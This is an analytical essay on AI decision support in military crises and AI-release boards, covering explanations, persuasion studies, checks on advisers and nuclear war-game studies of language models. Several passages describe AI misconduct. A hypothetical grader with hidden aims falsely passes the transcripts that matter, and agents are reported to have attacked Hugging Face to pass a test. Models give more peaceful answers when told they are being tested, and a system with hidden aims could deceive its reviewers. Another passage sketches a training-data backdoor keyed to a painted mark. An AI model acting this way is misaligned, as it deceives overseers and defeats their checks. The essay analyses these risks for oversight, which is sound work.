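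Some explanations of image recognition highlight the parts of a picture that most affected the result. Rudin shows an example in which nearly the same areas of a picture are highlighted to explain why it might show a husky and why it might show a flute. The highlighting shows which parts of the picture the system used, but not how it interpreted them.

Language models can write out their reasoning in ordinary sentences, but this text is itself an output of the model and may leave out whatever determined the answer. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that the written reasoning of its GPT-6 Astra model is harder to monitor than the previous model's.

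Staff can test an explanation by changing what it cites. If it cites guards, they can remove the guards from the image and run the tool again. If the tool's confidence stays at 87%, the guards were probably not the reason for it, although another factor may have been enough by itself to keep it there. Testing takes time, and people can read an explanation without doing it. The Israeli experiments suggest that seeing more detail makes people more willing to accept advice. Wood warns that explanations may create a false sense of security and make users less alert to signs that something is wrong. He thinks only research on real teams can show whether explanations help more than they harm.

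### When a commander may use an opaque system

Wood and Rebera think a commander should by default not use an opaque system if she can manage without it. They treat judgement as a limited resource that fatigue and stress use up and rest restores. She should consider using one when she expects to run out of judgement before she has made all the important decisions and can't recover enough of it in time.

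In one example, an enemy is massing aircraft and ground forces but has not attacked. The commander can handle the present threats, but she could not if the enemy opened a second front or began sabotage behind her lines. Her subordinates and superiors are equally busy, and her simpler, more predictable software can't do enough of the work. She might then let an opaque system analyse some of the surveillance data, which is decision support. She might also let it launch interceptors at incoming missiles by itself, which is delegation, but limited to targets that are not people.

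This makes sense because the commander should compare the tool with her own judgement at the time she will need it. If she is right 75% of the time when rested and 60% of the time after 20 hours awake, and the tool is right 70% of the time, she should prefer her own judgement when rested and the tool's when tired. But she still needs a track record to know that the tool is right 70% of the time. Wood and Rebera say that a commander should not use the system without some understanding of how it works and what mistakes it might make.

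A greater difficulty is that exhausted people are often bad at noticing how exhausted they are. Wood and Rebera rely on the commander to be honest and self-aware, and on superiors to withdraw the authority from people who are not, but in their example the superiors are overloaded too. An army could reduce the problem by deciding in advance that certain tasks go to the software after a set number of hours or alerts. Wood and Rebera doubt that general rules can replace the commander's own assessment, but accept them as a check on it.

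They also suggest that a commander who has delegated tasks should end the day with almost no capacity for judgement left, since otherwise she delegated too early. This is meant to stop people from losing skills through needless delegation. But it seems bad advice for a commander who may face an attack at midnight, and their own example shows why she should keep some of that capacity in reserve.

### People as handlers

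Wood's other paper proposes that soldiers should regard themselves as handlers of opaque systems, roughly like the handlers of military dogs. A handler can't see into a dog's mind, but knows from long familiarity when it is likely to misbehave. An owner may trust a pet more than an animal psychologist would, although the psychologist knows more about why the pet acts as it does.

Handlers would work with a system from its training onwards. They would see the data and the mistakes, and would try to trick the system to learn its limits. After each mission they would help technicians find out what had gone wrong. Wood also argues that this would make clear who is responsible for the system's mistakes.

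Wood acknowledges that the comparison has limits. A frightened dog makes one mistake in one place, while a fault in networked software can spread to many weapons at once. People may also become too attached to machines, as when one soldier ran 164 feet under machine-gun fire to recover a robot.

Deliberately tricking a system is useful whether or not the comparison with dogs holds. An AI company's safety staff could hide harmful transcripts among harmless ones and see which kinds the grader misses. Getting to know a system is harder. A dog handler sees most of the dog's mistakes within seconds, but an analyst may never learn whether a building held rockets. An update can also suddenly change how a system behaves, so that the user's earlier experience no longer applies. The approach therefore suits a vehicle detector that soldiers use every day better than an adviser on nuclear crises, which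 nobody could get to know through regular use.

### How advice can mislead without a visible error

Language models can flatter their users by agreeing with them. Suppose a director who favours release asks whether a model is safe, and the tool agrees with her 90% of the time whether or not the model is safe. The tool's agreement is no evidence of safety, but it will probably make her more confident. A board can test for flattery by having two people ask the same question, one who appears to favour release and one who appears to oppose it. Mistakes are also hardest to notice when they confirm what people already believe. The Lieber Institute's *Deciding with AI Systems* (2025) gives the example of software that identifies threats from the way people walk. It may mark a disabled civilian as a threat, and an officer who already suspects the person is unlikely to question the result.

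A briefing can also mislead even when everything in it is true. Suppose the new model passed six safety tests and failed two. A summary that describes only the six passes contains no false sentence for a reader to find. The omission may not be deliberate, because software that searches for "evidence that the model is safe" will tend to find the passes.

An enemy can corrupt a system's data without touching its software. Homeland Security News Wire's *The Data Is the Target* argues that taking in more data makes military tools more useful but also more exposed, particularly when armies mix their own intelligence with commercial and public sources. AI makes forged documents and images easy to produce. The article cites the Chinese ship that US forces nearly boarded as an example of the risks of combining sources. In the public accounts, though, the chatbot produced the false finding without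 any enemy's help, so the case shows the danger of bad analysis rather than of an attack on data.

An enemy who can alter the training data might also add pictures of launchers that carry a certain painted mark and label them as buses. The detector would then work normally in tests, where no launcher has the mark, but miss the enemy's marked launchers in battle.

When many advisers use one model, its errors reach all of them. Suppose ten brigades each use an AI tool to judge a similar building, and each tool is wrong 10% of the time. If the tools are unrelated, one brigade will be wrong on average, and all ten will almost never be wrong at once. If all ten use the same model and it makes the same mistake everywhere, the average is still one, but there is a 10% chance that all ten are wrong at once. A regulator would face the same problem if several AI companies used one model to grade their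 safety tests.

A system with aims of its own is the hardest case to detect. A grader that favoured the release of its successor could grade 3,990 transcripts honestly and wrongly pass the ten that mattered. Its record would look excellent, so a good record would not be enough to justify relying on it, even if the board had hundreds of past cases. AI systems do sometimes pursue goals that their developers did not intend. OpenAI's agents, for example, attacked Hugging Face while looking for ways to pass a test. But those agents were not advising anyone, and secretly distorting advice over a long period would be a different kind of behaviour.

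### How persuasive AI systems are

A misleading adviser is more dangerous if it is also persuasive. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute, the University of Oxford and other institutions compared AI and human persuaders in four experiments with 18,978 conversations (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*). People in Britain rated how far they agreed with a policy on a scale from 0 to 100, exchanged written messages with an AI or a human persuader, typically for about 14 minutes, and then rated the policy again. A comparison group instead chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

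| Human persuaders | Points by which they shifted opinions | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary people | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| The best from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| Elite debaters after about eight hours of coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters included four world champions. They had helped choose the topics, had spent about eight hours on paid research and could win £1,000. Among people who at first opposed the policy, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34% after talking to humans, depending on the group. In another experiment, AI was more than three times as effective as professional fundraisers at getting people to donate real money to Save the Children.

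The AI's advantage came largely from speed and volume. Its average reply had 294 words and appeared almost at once, while debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (a difference of 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −1.7 to 1.6). The AI's lead was only a little smaller among people who knew more about the issue (5.4 points, compared with 7.0 among the less informed).

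*Study reveals how conversational AI can exert influence over political beliefs* (University of Oxford, 2025) describes an earlier study of nearly 77,000 participants by the two institutions. The newer study is more useful here because it compares AI with people who are very good at persuasion.

Neither study tested generals or directors. The participants had no responsibility for the policies and no colleagues to consult, and the developers of a support tool would not normally instruct it to persuade. A shift in opinion also doesn't show whether people were misled, since good evidence should change minds too. Still, Hackenburg and colleagues warn that a system with harmful aims could persuade its auditors, and their results make this more credible. A board member cannot check six replies of 294 words in 14 minutes. The directors could ask for short written answers and take a day to check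 them, but shorter answers leave more out, and even the slowed-down AI was about as persuasive as a coached debater.

### Checks on an adviser

| Check | What it can catch | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Independent second system | Errors that only one system makes | Errors that both make, for instance because they use the same database |
| Links to sources | Invented or distorted claims | Omitted evidence and forged sources |
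| Stated uncertainty | Cases that the tool finds difficult | Confident mistakes |
| Logs | How an error happened, and whether it keeps happening | Usually the first error, until it has done harm |
| Adversarial review | Weak arguments and many omissions | Facts that neither side knows |
| Tests on past decisions | Regular errors in familiar situations | Errors that appear only in new situations |

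How much a second system helps depends on how different it is from the first. Suppose two systems are each right 90% of the time. If their errors are unrelated, they will disagree in 18% of cases, which people can examine, and they will both be wrong in 1.2% of the cases where they agree. If half of each system's errors come from a shared fault, that 1.2% rises to 5.8%.

A board may not have time to follow every link from a briefing to its sources, but it can check a random sample. If four of a briefing's 40 claims have no support in their sources, checking ten at random has a 70% chance of exposing at least one. To find what the briefing omits, the board needs someone to search for evidence against the recommendation without starting from the briefing.

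A stated probability usually assumes that the data are sound. Suppose the tool gives an 87% chance of rockets, but there is a 10% chance that the enemy planted the evidence, and if it did, the chance of rockets is only 20%. The commander should then work with about 80% (0.9 × 0.87 + 0.1 × 0.2). The tool can't easily make this correction, because a good forgery resembles genuine data. Someone who knows how the enemy practises deception has to estimate the chance that the evidence was planted.

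Logs should record the data, the model version, the exact question and what the person saw on the screen. Investigators could then run the case again and find which input produced the error. A log that keeps only the model's written reasoning is less useful, since that reasoning may omit the real cause. Logs can also help before a decision if the decision-maker receives them with the advice, and they might have helped in this way in the case of the Chinese ship.

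In adversarial review, a person or a second AI argues against the recommendation. This is probably the best way to find omissions, such as the two failed safety tests, provided the reviewer can see the original files. But the results on persuasion suggest that a more persuasive reviewer could also talk the board out of good advice. It would help to give both sides the same short word limit and to ask each for claims that staff can check before the vote.

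Tests on past decisions are less informative when a language model's training data included how the events turned out. Testers can change the names and details, or alter a decisive fact so that the outcome would be reversed, and see whether the advice changes. If a tool gives the same advice about a past missile crisis when the satellite photographs are altered to show no missiles, it is relying on memorized information about the crisis rather than the evidence.

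A board with several weeks can use all six checks, but a commander with an hour may manage only one. She would usually learn more from a look at the warehouse by an observer or a different kind of sensor than from another analysis of the same data. If the system might have aims of its own, people should choose what to check at random and only after it has finished, so that it can't limit its honesty to the parts they will check.

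## What language models advise in simulated crises

A language model's training data may include how past crises ended, so researchers usually test the model on invented crises, which they can run hundreds of times with small changes. Most of these studies examine whether models escalate, meaning raise the level of violence or threat.

### How a crisis simulation works

*AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026) describes a simulation in which two language models lead rival nuclear powers. Each model first reads a scenario describing the dispute, both countries' forces and the character of their leaders. In one scenario, the countries compete for the last accessible deposits of rare minerals, and whichever country controls more territory after 15 turns gets everything.

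Each turn, both models choose from an action ladder, a list of options ordered by how violent they are. The strategist Herman Kahn devised the best-known ladder during the Cold War. Payne's ladder has 30 options, from complete surrender to a nuclear attack on cities, each with a value between −95 and 1,000. The models receive only the descriptions of the options, not the values.

In each turn, each model writes an assessment of the situation, then predicts its opponent's next move, then picks a public signal and an action, which need not match. Neither model sees the other's choice until both have chosen. The software shows each model what its opponent signalled and did over the last five turns, and it shows serious deceptions for longer.

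The scoring favors the country that takes the more forceful action. If one country exchanges artillery fire (60) while the other tests a nuclear weapon as a demonstration (250), the second country gains territory in proportion to the difference between the two values. A lead of five points wins the game. At nuclear levels, there is also a 5 to 15% chance of an accident, in which the software replaces the chosen action with one up to three rungs higher. Only the country that had the accident learns that it was unintended.

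### Leaders, advisers and imitations of people

A language model in a simulated crisis can play a leader, in which case the actions it chooses take effect, or advise a leader, who may reject its recommendations. Researchers can also ask a model to imitate human players. It should then reproduce their mistakes too, so a model that accurately imitates a reckless general would give bad advice.

Results for one role may not hold for another. Suppose a leader without AI would make a nuclear threat in 1% of crises. She then gets a tool that recommends a nuclear threat in 20% of crises, and she accepts 10% of those recommendations. If she behaves as before in the other crises, she makes a nuclear threat in 2.8% of all crises (0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.01). If she accepted only 1% of the recommendations, the rate would stay at 1%. Researchers can estimate the 20% from simulations without people, but not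 how often she accepts the advice.

In one of two 2024 studies that shaped this research, Rivera and colleagues had models play leaders. *Managing Escalation in Off-the-Shelf Large Language Models* (2025) describes how eight model-run countries chose among 27 actions over 14 simulated days, starting from peace, an invasion or a cyberattack. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that all five models tested showed some escalation, even from a neutral start. Later researchers have adapted the method to other questions, such as legal and moral harm in *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025).

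Lamparth and colleagues compared models with national security experts in a simulated crisis between the United States and China. In Payne's summary, the models were significantly more aggressive than the experts. Touchent (2026), in *Don't Want Your LLM to Recommend Nuclear Strike?*, quotes the researchers themselves as saying that models "can be more aggressive" and that changes to the scenario affect them significantly.

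### Payne's nuclear games

Payne ran 21 games with GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. Each pair of models played six games, and each model also played one against a copy of itself. Nine games were open-ended, with a limit of 40 turns, and 12 had a deadline after 12 to 20 turns. The last two columns of the table below include the games that models played against themselves.

| Model | Wins against other models, open-ended | Wins against other models, with a deadline | Reached level 450 or higher | Reached all-out nuclear war |
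|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 6 of 6 | 2 of 6 | 86% | 0% |
| GPT-5.2 | 0 of 4 | 6 of 8 | 64% | 14% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 1 of 4 | 3 of 8 | 79% | 7% |

GPT-5.2 changed the most between open-ended games and games with a deadline. The median of its highest action per game rose from 175, which means moving tactical nuclear weapons forward, to 900 with a deadline. In one game, it showed restraint for 18 turns while losing territory, then ordered several tactical nuclear strikes on the 19th of 20 turns. An accident turned these into all-out nuclear war. Its opponent, Gemini, had predicted a purely conventional attack. GPT-5.2's other all-out nuclear war was also an accident, whereas Gemini's was a deliberate choice on the fourth turn of another game.

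The change in GPT-5.2's wins could be luck. If its six wins had fallen at random among its 12 games against other models, a split this lopsided would happen about 6% of the time. The change in its actions is harder to attribute to luck, because it reached level 450 in 17% of its open-ended games and in every game with a deadline.

However, the deadline may not be the cause, because the games with deadlines also had different scenarios. The open-ended games were about alliances and rising powers. In some of the others, the country faced the threat of a nuclear first strike or the overthrow of its government, and the instructions for the first-strike scenario include the sentence "Success requires decisive nuclear action." Payne acknowledges that he cannot fully separate the effects of the deadline and the scenario. He also writes that GPT-5.2 held back in the first-strike scenario when no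 deadline was enforced. That would be the right comparison, but his list of open-ended games doesn't include that scenario. Running each scenario with and without a deadline would settle the question.

### Whether the 95% refers to threats or use

People often quote the study's 95% figure, sometimes as the share of games with nuclear threats and sometimes as the share with nuclear use. Payne uses it for both. He writes in one passage that both sides engaged in nuclear signalling in 95% of games. Signalling begins at level 125, where a country announces that it is considering nuclear weapons. In another passage, he writes that "tactical nuclear use", which he defines as level 450 or higher, occurred in 95% of games.

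Both figures fit his data. Each of the 21 games had two players, and 41 of the 42 players reached level 125, so both sides reached it in 20 games, or 95%. Only 32 players reached level 450, but they could easily be spread over 20 games. The remaining game would be the one GPT-5.2 played against itself in the alliance scenario, which never went above 125.

But the range from level 450 up includes two threats, at 850 and 950, in which a country targets cities or prepares a strategic strike without firing. Payne mentions three occasions when a country threatened a strategic strike without anyone having used a nuclear weapon. If that count is complete, nuclear weapons were used in at least 17 games (81%) and at most 20, though some of those uses may have been accidents. The 95% figure is therefore accurate for nuclear signalling by both sides, but it may overstate nuclear use.

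A share of games also sounds more alarming than a share of choices, which is more relevant to a leader who consults a model once. The models made about 650 choices. In 28 of them, a model chose level 450 or higher and the game continued. Choices on the last turn of each game could add at most 42 more, so between 4% and 11% of all choices were at or above that level.

### Why no model made a concession

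Eight of the 30 options were concessions, ranging from a symbolic gesture to complete surrender. No model ever chose one, even when it was losing badly. The most conciliatory action the models took was to return all forces to their positions before the crisis, which they chose 45 times, or about 7% of the time.

Payne suggests that training may make models able to escalate but not to give in, or that they treat any concession as ruinous to their reputation. A simpler explanation is that, under the rules, one country's gain was always the other's loss, so they could not reach a settlement that left both better off, as the United States and the Soviet Union did over Cuba. Several scenarios also included a warning that backing down would lead to further defeats.

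The rules don't fully explain why the models never conceded. Against an opponent at level 125, returning to the starting position would have left a gap of 125, and the smallest concession (−5) would have widened it to only 130. A human player might have tried that concession once to see how the opponent responded. Researchers could test whether the rules are responsible by adding a reward for mutual withdrawal. If the models still never conceded, the cause would more likely lie in the models.

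Threats rarely worked either. After one country took a nuclear-level action, its opponent de-escalated only 25% of the time. This may also reflect the scoring, since a country that responded to a threat with restraint would lose territory.

### Recommendations that change from one run to the next

In *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark*, Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues (2026) asked models to recommend what a country should do, whereas Payne had models lead countries. The researchers, from the Center for Strategic and International Studies in Washington and the company Scale AI, used 151 scenarios written by experts. Half concerned escalation in a crisis, and the others concerned arms control, acquiring nuclear weapons or stopping another country from acquiring them. The researchers varied the countries in the scenarios and added sentences about the danger, which produced 9,514 prompts.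 Eight models answered each prompt five times, giving about 380,000 answers.

In the escalation scenarios, a model could recommend not escalating, threatening conventional force, using conventional force, threatening nuclear force, or using nuclear force. ERNIE 4.5 recommended one of the two nuclear options in 8% of its answers, and GLM-4.7 did so in 23%. Nearly all of these recommendations were for threats. Every model recommended using nuclear force in less than 2% of its answers, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 never recommended it.

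The models often gave different answers to the same prompt. The answers from all five runs matched on only 43% of the escalation prompts, and on 24% of these prompts the same model recommended a nuclear option in some runs and a non-nuclear option in others. If a model has a 20% chance of recommending a nuclear threat each time someone asks about a certain crisis, an officer who asks once will probably not see that recommendation. If five officers ask separately, there is a 67% chance (1 − 0.8⁵) that at least one of them will. Each officer may assume the model would give the same answer every time. An officer can avoid this mistake by asking several times and reporting all the answers.

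A consistent model can still be unsafe. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview gave the most consistent answers in these scenarios but also recommended nuclear use most often, in 1.9% of cases.

The country being advised affected how often models recommended nuclear options more than the added sentences about danger did. On average, models recommended them in 31% of cases when advising North Korea and about 10% when advising the United States. Some of this difference may be sensible, because countries have different nuclear policies. In a follow-up check, a quarter of the answers for China mentioned its policy of not using nuclear weapons first. Adding sentences about a threat to the country's survival and a possible strategic nuclear strike raised the rate significantly for three models, by 8.3 percentage points for DeepSeek-V3.2 and about four points each for GPT-5.2 and GLM-4.7.

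A model that is cautious in a crisis may still be uncooperative about arms control. Claude was among the least forceful models in the escalation scenarios, but it refused to cooperate on arms control more often than five of the other seven models. The answer options offered may have exaggerated such refusals. When Jensen and colleagues added "None of the above" to a few arms-control questions, models chose it in 14 of 24 answers, and all 14 proposed cooperation with conditions.

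### The language of the prompt

Touchent tested whether the language of a prompt changes nuclear recommendations. Nine models advised an invented country, Alpha, on the last move of a board game. Alpha had nuclear weapons and was competing for a resource with Beta, which had none and could not retaliate. The prompt told the model that Alpha's leaders expected to win, and didn't mention civilians or morality. Each model answered 30 times for every combination of language (English, Japanese, French or Portuguese) and situation (Alpha losing, level or winning).

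The table shows how often five of the models recommended a nuclear launch in English and Japanese.

| Model | Losing: English / Japanese | Level: English / Japanese | Winning: English / Japanese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 90% / 43% | 0% / 0% | 0% / 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 97% / 90% | 93% / 17% | 40% / 0% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 10% / 0% | 33% / 0% | 7% / 0% |
| Gemini Pro 3.1 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 100% | 53% / 13% |
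| GPT-5.2 | 100% / 100% | 100% / 93% | 100% / 97% |

Using Japanese made the Claude models much less likely to recommend a launch. It changed Gemini Pro's recommendations only when Alpha was already winning. GPT-5.2 and the four models not shown recommended a launch in most cases in every language.

The models' written reasoning also differed by language. Sonnet tended to write about the best strategy in English, but in Japanese it often brought up the moral cost or millions of lives, although the prompt mentioned neither. Even in English, when Alpha was winning, Sonnet recommended a launch in 1 of the 13 answers that used moral terms, compared with 11 of the 17 that didn't. This doesn't show that the moral terms caused the restraint, since the model produced the reasoning and the recommendation together.

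In a further test, Touchent kept the prompt in English and changed only the language Sonnet was told to reason in. When its side was winning, Sonnet recommended a launch 93% of the time if told to reason in English and 37% if told to reason in Japanese. A skewed translation can't explain this difference, because the prompt was in English both times. It could explain part of the difference in the main test, where Claude had translated the prompts into Japanese.

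Sonnet recommended a launch in 40% of cases without the instruction to reason in English, and adding that instruction alone raised the rate to 93% in the same cases. A staff officer might add such an instruction to make the answer easier to read, without knowing that it could change the recommendation.

Writing in Japanese had little effect on the advice of five of the nine models, so it is not a reliable safeguard. Changing languages can also make advice more aggressive. When the side it advised was winning, Gemini Pro recommended a launch in 53% of cases in English but 100% in French and Portuguese. Allies who gave the same model the same facts in their own languages could receive opposite advice.

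### When a model is told it is being tested

*Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment* (Chupilkin, 2026) found that adding one sentence to a prompt can also make models look more peaceful. Chupilkin asked 20 models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, to play a leader and rate from 0 to 100 how willing they were to start a war. He varied the chance of success, public support, civilian and military deaths, and economic cost. Half of the prompts began with the added sentence, which told the model it was being tested for alignment with human values.

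That sentence lowered the average rating from 20.7 to 7.3. Every model's average fell, and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview's dropped from 26.8 to almost zero. The chance of success had the largest effect on the rating for 17 of the 20 models without the sentence, but civilian deaths had the largest effect for 12 when it was included.

The sentence hardly changed the average weight that the models gave to civilian deaths, once Chupilkin adjusted for the narrower range of ratings. Civilian deaths became the largest factor for more models because the weight on success and public support fell. An army that tested an adviser under an obvious "safety test" label could therefore choose a model that gives quite different advice in ordinary use.

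### From simulated crises to real advice

Three of these studies tested GPT-5.2, with very different results.

| Study | GPT-5.2's task | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Payne | Lead a country over many turns | Reached level 450 or higher in 64% of games |
| Jensen and colleagues | Recommend one of five options to a real country | Recommended nuclear use in under 2% of escalation answers |
| Touchent | Recommend the last move of a board game | Recommended a nuclear launch in 93 to 100% of runs, depending on language and situation |

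Both Touchent and Jensen and colleagues used the model as an adviser, so its role does not explain why their results differ. The instructions are a more likely cause. Touchent's prompt set winning as the goal and ruled out retaliation, so a launch guaranteed victory and had no downside in the game. None of these percentages is a general measure of how often GPT-5.2 would recommend using nuclear weapons.

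Touchent used a board game because several models refused to answer when he asked directly about a nuclear strike. A real leader might get the same refusal, which a game can't show. But people may also ask real tools for advice without mentioning everything they care about. If the commander in the earlier example asks only how to destroy the rockets before dawn, the tool's advice may leave out the families in the basement.

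The simulated crises also posed no real danger to the models. Payne suggests that fear helped restrain Kennedy and Khrushchev in 1962, and that models may lack it. People in war games don't face real nuclear war either, so a fair comparison would put people and models through the same game. Payne, Touchent, and Jensen and colleagues did not collect human answers to their own scenarios, so nobody knows whether people would have escalated less.

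*LLMs as Strategic Actors* (Solopova, Skorik and colleagues, 2026) compared six models with groups of students at US universities on the same four crisis exercises. In the first round, models chose the same action as the students in 25 to 54% of cases. In the second, agreement fell to 16 to 33%. Since each decision offered three to six actions, random guessing would match the students about 17 to 33% of the time.

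Part of the fall in agreement after the first round may come from the mix of exercises, because the exercise with the highest agreement, about a wildfire, had only one round. Gemini 3 matched the students in about 34 of 63 first-round decisions. If 14 of those matches came from the 18 wildfire decisions, it matched them in 44% of the others, and its agreement on those exercises fell from 44% to 33% rather than from 54% to 33%. Both the students and the models chose more severe actions in the second round, so escalation over time is not unique to AI. It is unclear how often two groups of students would have agreed with each other, and students are not experienced leaders.

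Newer models have replaced several of those tested, and Payne's version of Claude dates from May 2025. Their successors may be safer or more dangerous, and only testing would show which. Even models from the same generation differ. When the two sides were level, Claude Sonnet 4.6 recommended a launch in 93% of the English runs, while Claude Opus 4.6 never did. Systems in military use may also behave differently because they have their own instructions, documents and tools. A defence ministry would need to test its own system and retest it after each update.

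### Experiments in which people receive the advice

The most useful experiment would give people a model's advice during a simulated crisis and measure whether it changes what they do, but there is very little evidence of this kind. A search of research papers published since 2025 found no such experiment, and Jensen and colleagues say that studies of people working with models still need to be done. The experiments with soldiers described earlier were about aircraft and strikes on individual targets, so they don't show whether a president would follow advice to threaten nuclear war.

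The closest study the search found, *Choose Your Agent* (2026), is about bargaining. People played negotiation games with access to an AI that advised them, coached them or made decisions for them. Players could revise the adviser's recommendation but could not veto the decisions of an AI acting for them. Researchers could compare the same arrangements in a crisis game, although the stakes in a war are far higher than in a bargaining game.

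Cost is one reason such experiments are rare. *The Prompt War* (2025) points out that researchers can't run war games with both people and AI often enough to isolate what drives the results. Suppose advice from an aggressive model doubled the share of teams that made a nuclear threat, from 10% to 20%. To have an 80% chance of detecting this, researchers would need about 200 teams with the advice and 200 without it, or 2,000 people at five per team. Short written scenarios for individuals would be cheaper, but they would leave out the arguments among advisers that shape real decisions.

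Some participants should receive advice from a restrained model, some from an aggressive model, and some no advice at all. Without the last group, researchers could not tell whether a difference between the first two arose because the restrained model calmed people down or because the aggressive one stirred them up.

### Using simulations to examine assumptions

Payne argues that simulations can help strategists explore how crises unfold, as Kahn's ladder and the economist Thomas Schelling's stylised examples of bargaining did. Language models can play thousands of games, which would be far too expensive with people. Payne does not propose letting the models make nuclear decisions.

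Simulated crises can be useful to strategists who use them to find possibilities and don't treat the results as probabilities. Some theories of deterrence hold that a crisis is more stable when each side believes the other's threats. In Payne's game between two copies of Claude, each rated the other as highly credible, yet the crisis escalated to nuclear use by the fourth turn. One game can't refute these theories, but it can prompt a planner to ask what else must be true for credible threats to keep the peace.

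A planner could use a simulation to look for weaknesses in a plan. Suppose the plan assumes that a rival will back down after a nuclear alert. The planner writes down why the rival would do so, then runs the crisis many times with different models, prompts and scoring rules. If the simulated rival often escalates because it reads a pause as weakness, the planner can ask people who know the real rival whether its leaders might do the same. If the simulated rival always backs down, this is little evidence that the plan is safe, because the models may all be wrong in the same way as the planner.

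## Arguments for and against a human final decision

Even if an AI tool gave better advice than most officers or directors and had passed every existing test, a government could still insist that only a person may order a strike, and an AI company could still leave every release decision to its board. Most of the arguments for and against such rules come from two older debates, one about autonomous weapons and one about software in courts and welfare offices. Several of these arguments need changing before they apply to decision support, which already leaves the decision with a person.

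### Someone must be answerable

Matthias (2004) argued in *The responsibility gap* that a machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory can create a responsibility gap, where nobody had enough control over what it did to deserve the blame. With an ordinary product such as a candle, people blame whoever lit it if it burns down a house, or the manufacturer if it unexpectedly explodes. But in one of Matthias's examples, an office elevator that adapts to the building's traffic leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and he misses an important meeting. The elevator's users could not control it, and its manufacturer could not predict what it would learn.

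Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, applied the idea to war. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that bombs soldiers who have laid down their weapons, perhaps because it calculates that guarding prisoners would cost too much. His argument, extended to support a human final decision, has five steps:

1. In a just war, someone must be able to answer for each death. Enemies deserve that much respect, and their relatives deserve to know who killed them and why.
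2. People can fairly answer only for what they control.
3. Nobody controls an autonomous weapon's choice of target. Its programmers cannot predict the choice, its commander does not make it, and nobody can punish a machine that cannot suffer.
4. A person who makes the final decision does control the choice.
5. A person should therefore make the final decision.

Sparrow's own paper contains the best objection to step 4. A fighter pilot may rely on a display in which AI has marked each aircraft as friend or foe. If a mark is wrong, the pilot controls the trigger but not the information used to decide whether to fire. The commander in the earlier example is in the same position if the tool misses the families in the warehouse basement. One reply is that she controls whether to rely on the tool, so she can be held responsible for trusting it without good evidence. This reply is fair if she had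 time to check and permission to refuse, but if her superiors gave her 20 seconds, they should be held responsible for the result.

Other philosophers reject step 3. Some think a senior official could accept responsibility in advance for whatever a weapon does, and others think that many people share the responsibility. Ringquist and Thompson imagine someone who designs an AI model that chooses which track a runaway trolley takes, and they hold the designer partly responsible for who dies. Sparrow compares autonomous weapons to child soldiers, who choose whom to shoot but are not fully responsible for their choices, and he argues that their commander doesn't control them. But most people would blame the commander for sending children into battle, and they could similarly blame an officer for using a weapon that nobody could predict.

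Matthias did not conclude that a person must approve every output. His examples include a system that diagnoses lung cancer in remote areas, where there is no pathologist to check it. He thought societies could not do without such machines and needed new ways of assigning responsibility. Societies already share the cost of blameless accidents through taxes and insurance. But to learn why someone died, a family also needs a named person who had real control over whether to trust the system and can explain the decision.

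### A decision by a legitimate authority

Even if a software supplier answered for every mistake, people could object that it had no right to decide whom to bomb.

1. A government owes the people whose lives it puts at risk a decision by someone with the right to make it.
2. That right comes from a process, such as an election or a lawful appointment, that lets citizens challenge decision-makers and remove them.
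3. Software has not acquired the right through any such process.
4. A person who has the right should therefore decide.

The War on the Rocks commentary also argues that countries have sided with the West because law, democratic accountability and independent scrutiny limit how Western states use force. In its example, mentioned earlier, of a lawful strike that would end ceasefire talks, the target is an enemy commander who is responsible for scores of deaths and is about to leave his compound for an unknown place. The government has to weigh the soldiers he might kill later against the chance of peace, and it could hardly defend its choice by pointing to a software ranking.

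Step 3 could stop being true. A parliament could authorise a system for a defined task, just as it authorises unelected officials. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, proposes that agencies publish their reasons for using an algorithm and use it only after democratic review and approval. However, lawmakers can approve only the kinds of case they foresee, which could include automatic missile defence but hardly the strike on the compound.

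People harmed by a model that an AI company released chose neither the company's board nor its software. If legitimacy is the reason to keep software out of the final decision, it is also a reason to give that decision to a public regulator instead of the board.

### Hidden aims and unforeseen cases

Many researchers who study AI alignment worry about systems whose aims differ from those their developers intended.

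1. Training rewards what a system does, so a system can behave well without having the intended aims.
2. Tests may miss the difference, especially as models get better at recognising tests.
3. If such a system's outputs took effect directly, it could do great harm before anyone noticed.
4. A person should therefore be able to refuse each output.

The objection to step 4 is that the system could deceive or persuade the person. How much a reviewer helps depends on how many chances she gets. Suppose she notices something wrong with 5% of harmful recommendations. If the system needs her approval for 100 of them, and each gives her an independent chance to notice, she will almost certainly catch at least one (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰, or over 99%). If one recommendation is enough, as with a nuclear strike, her chance is 5%. A fixed policy helps more than vigilance against a single decisive recommendation.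 For example, a president could refuse to launch on the system's advice unless independent evidence supports it.

Wood and Rebera give a reason for human judgement that applies even if the system has no aims of its own.

1. War produces situations that no training data covers.
2. People can notice that something matters without having been told to look for it.
3. AI systems cannot do this reliably.
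4. A person should therefore judge such situations.

In "naked soldier" cases, a soldier could lawfully shoot an enemy but hesitates on seeing him bathing or enjoying the sunshine. A targeting system might identify the enemy correctly and miss whatever made the soldier hesitate.

Step 3 could become false as systems improve. Claude Sonnet's unprompted remarks about the moral cost of a nuclear launch, described earlier, hint at this, but they depended too much on the language to be reliable. Step 2 also holds only if the person sees enough of the situation. Petrov could doubt the alarm because he knew how many missiles the computer had reported. A commander who sees an enemy soldier only as an outline on a map has no way to notice that the soldier is bathing.

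### Officials who can refuse orders

Forethought has also studied AI-enabled coups, in which a small group uses AI to seize power. Its concern about such coups is an argument for keeping people in the jobs through which governments use force.

1. Anyone who wants to seize power illegally needs many other people to carry out orders.
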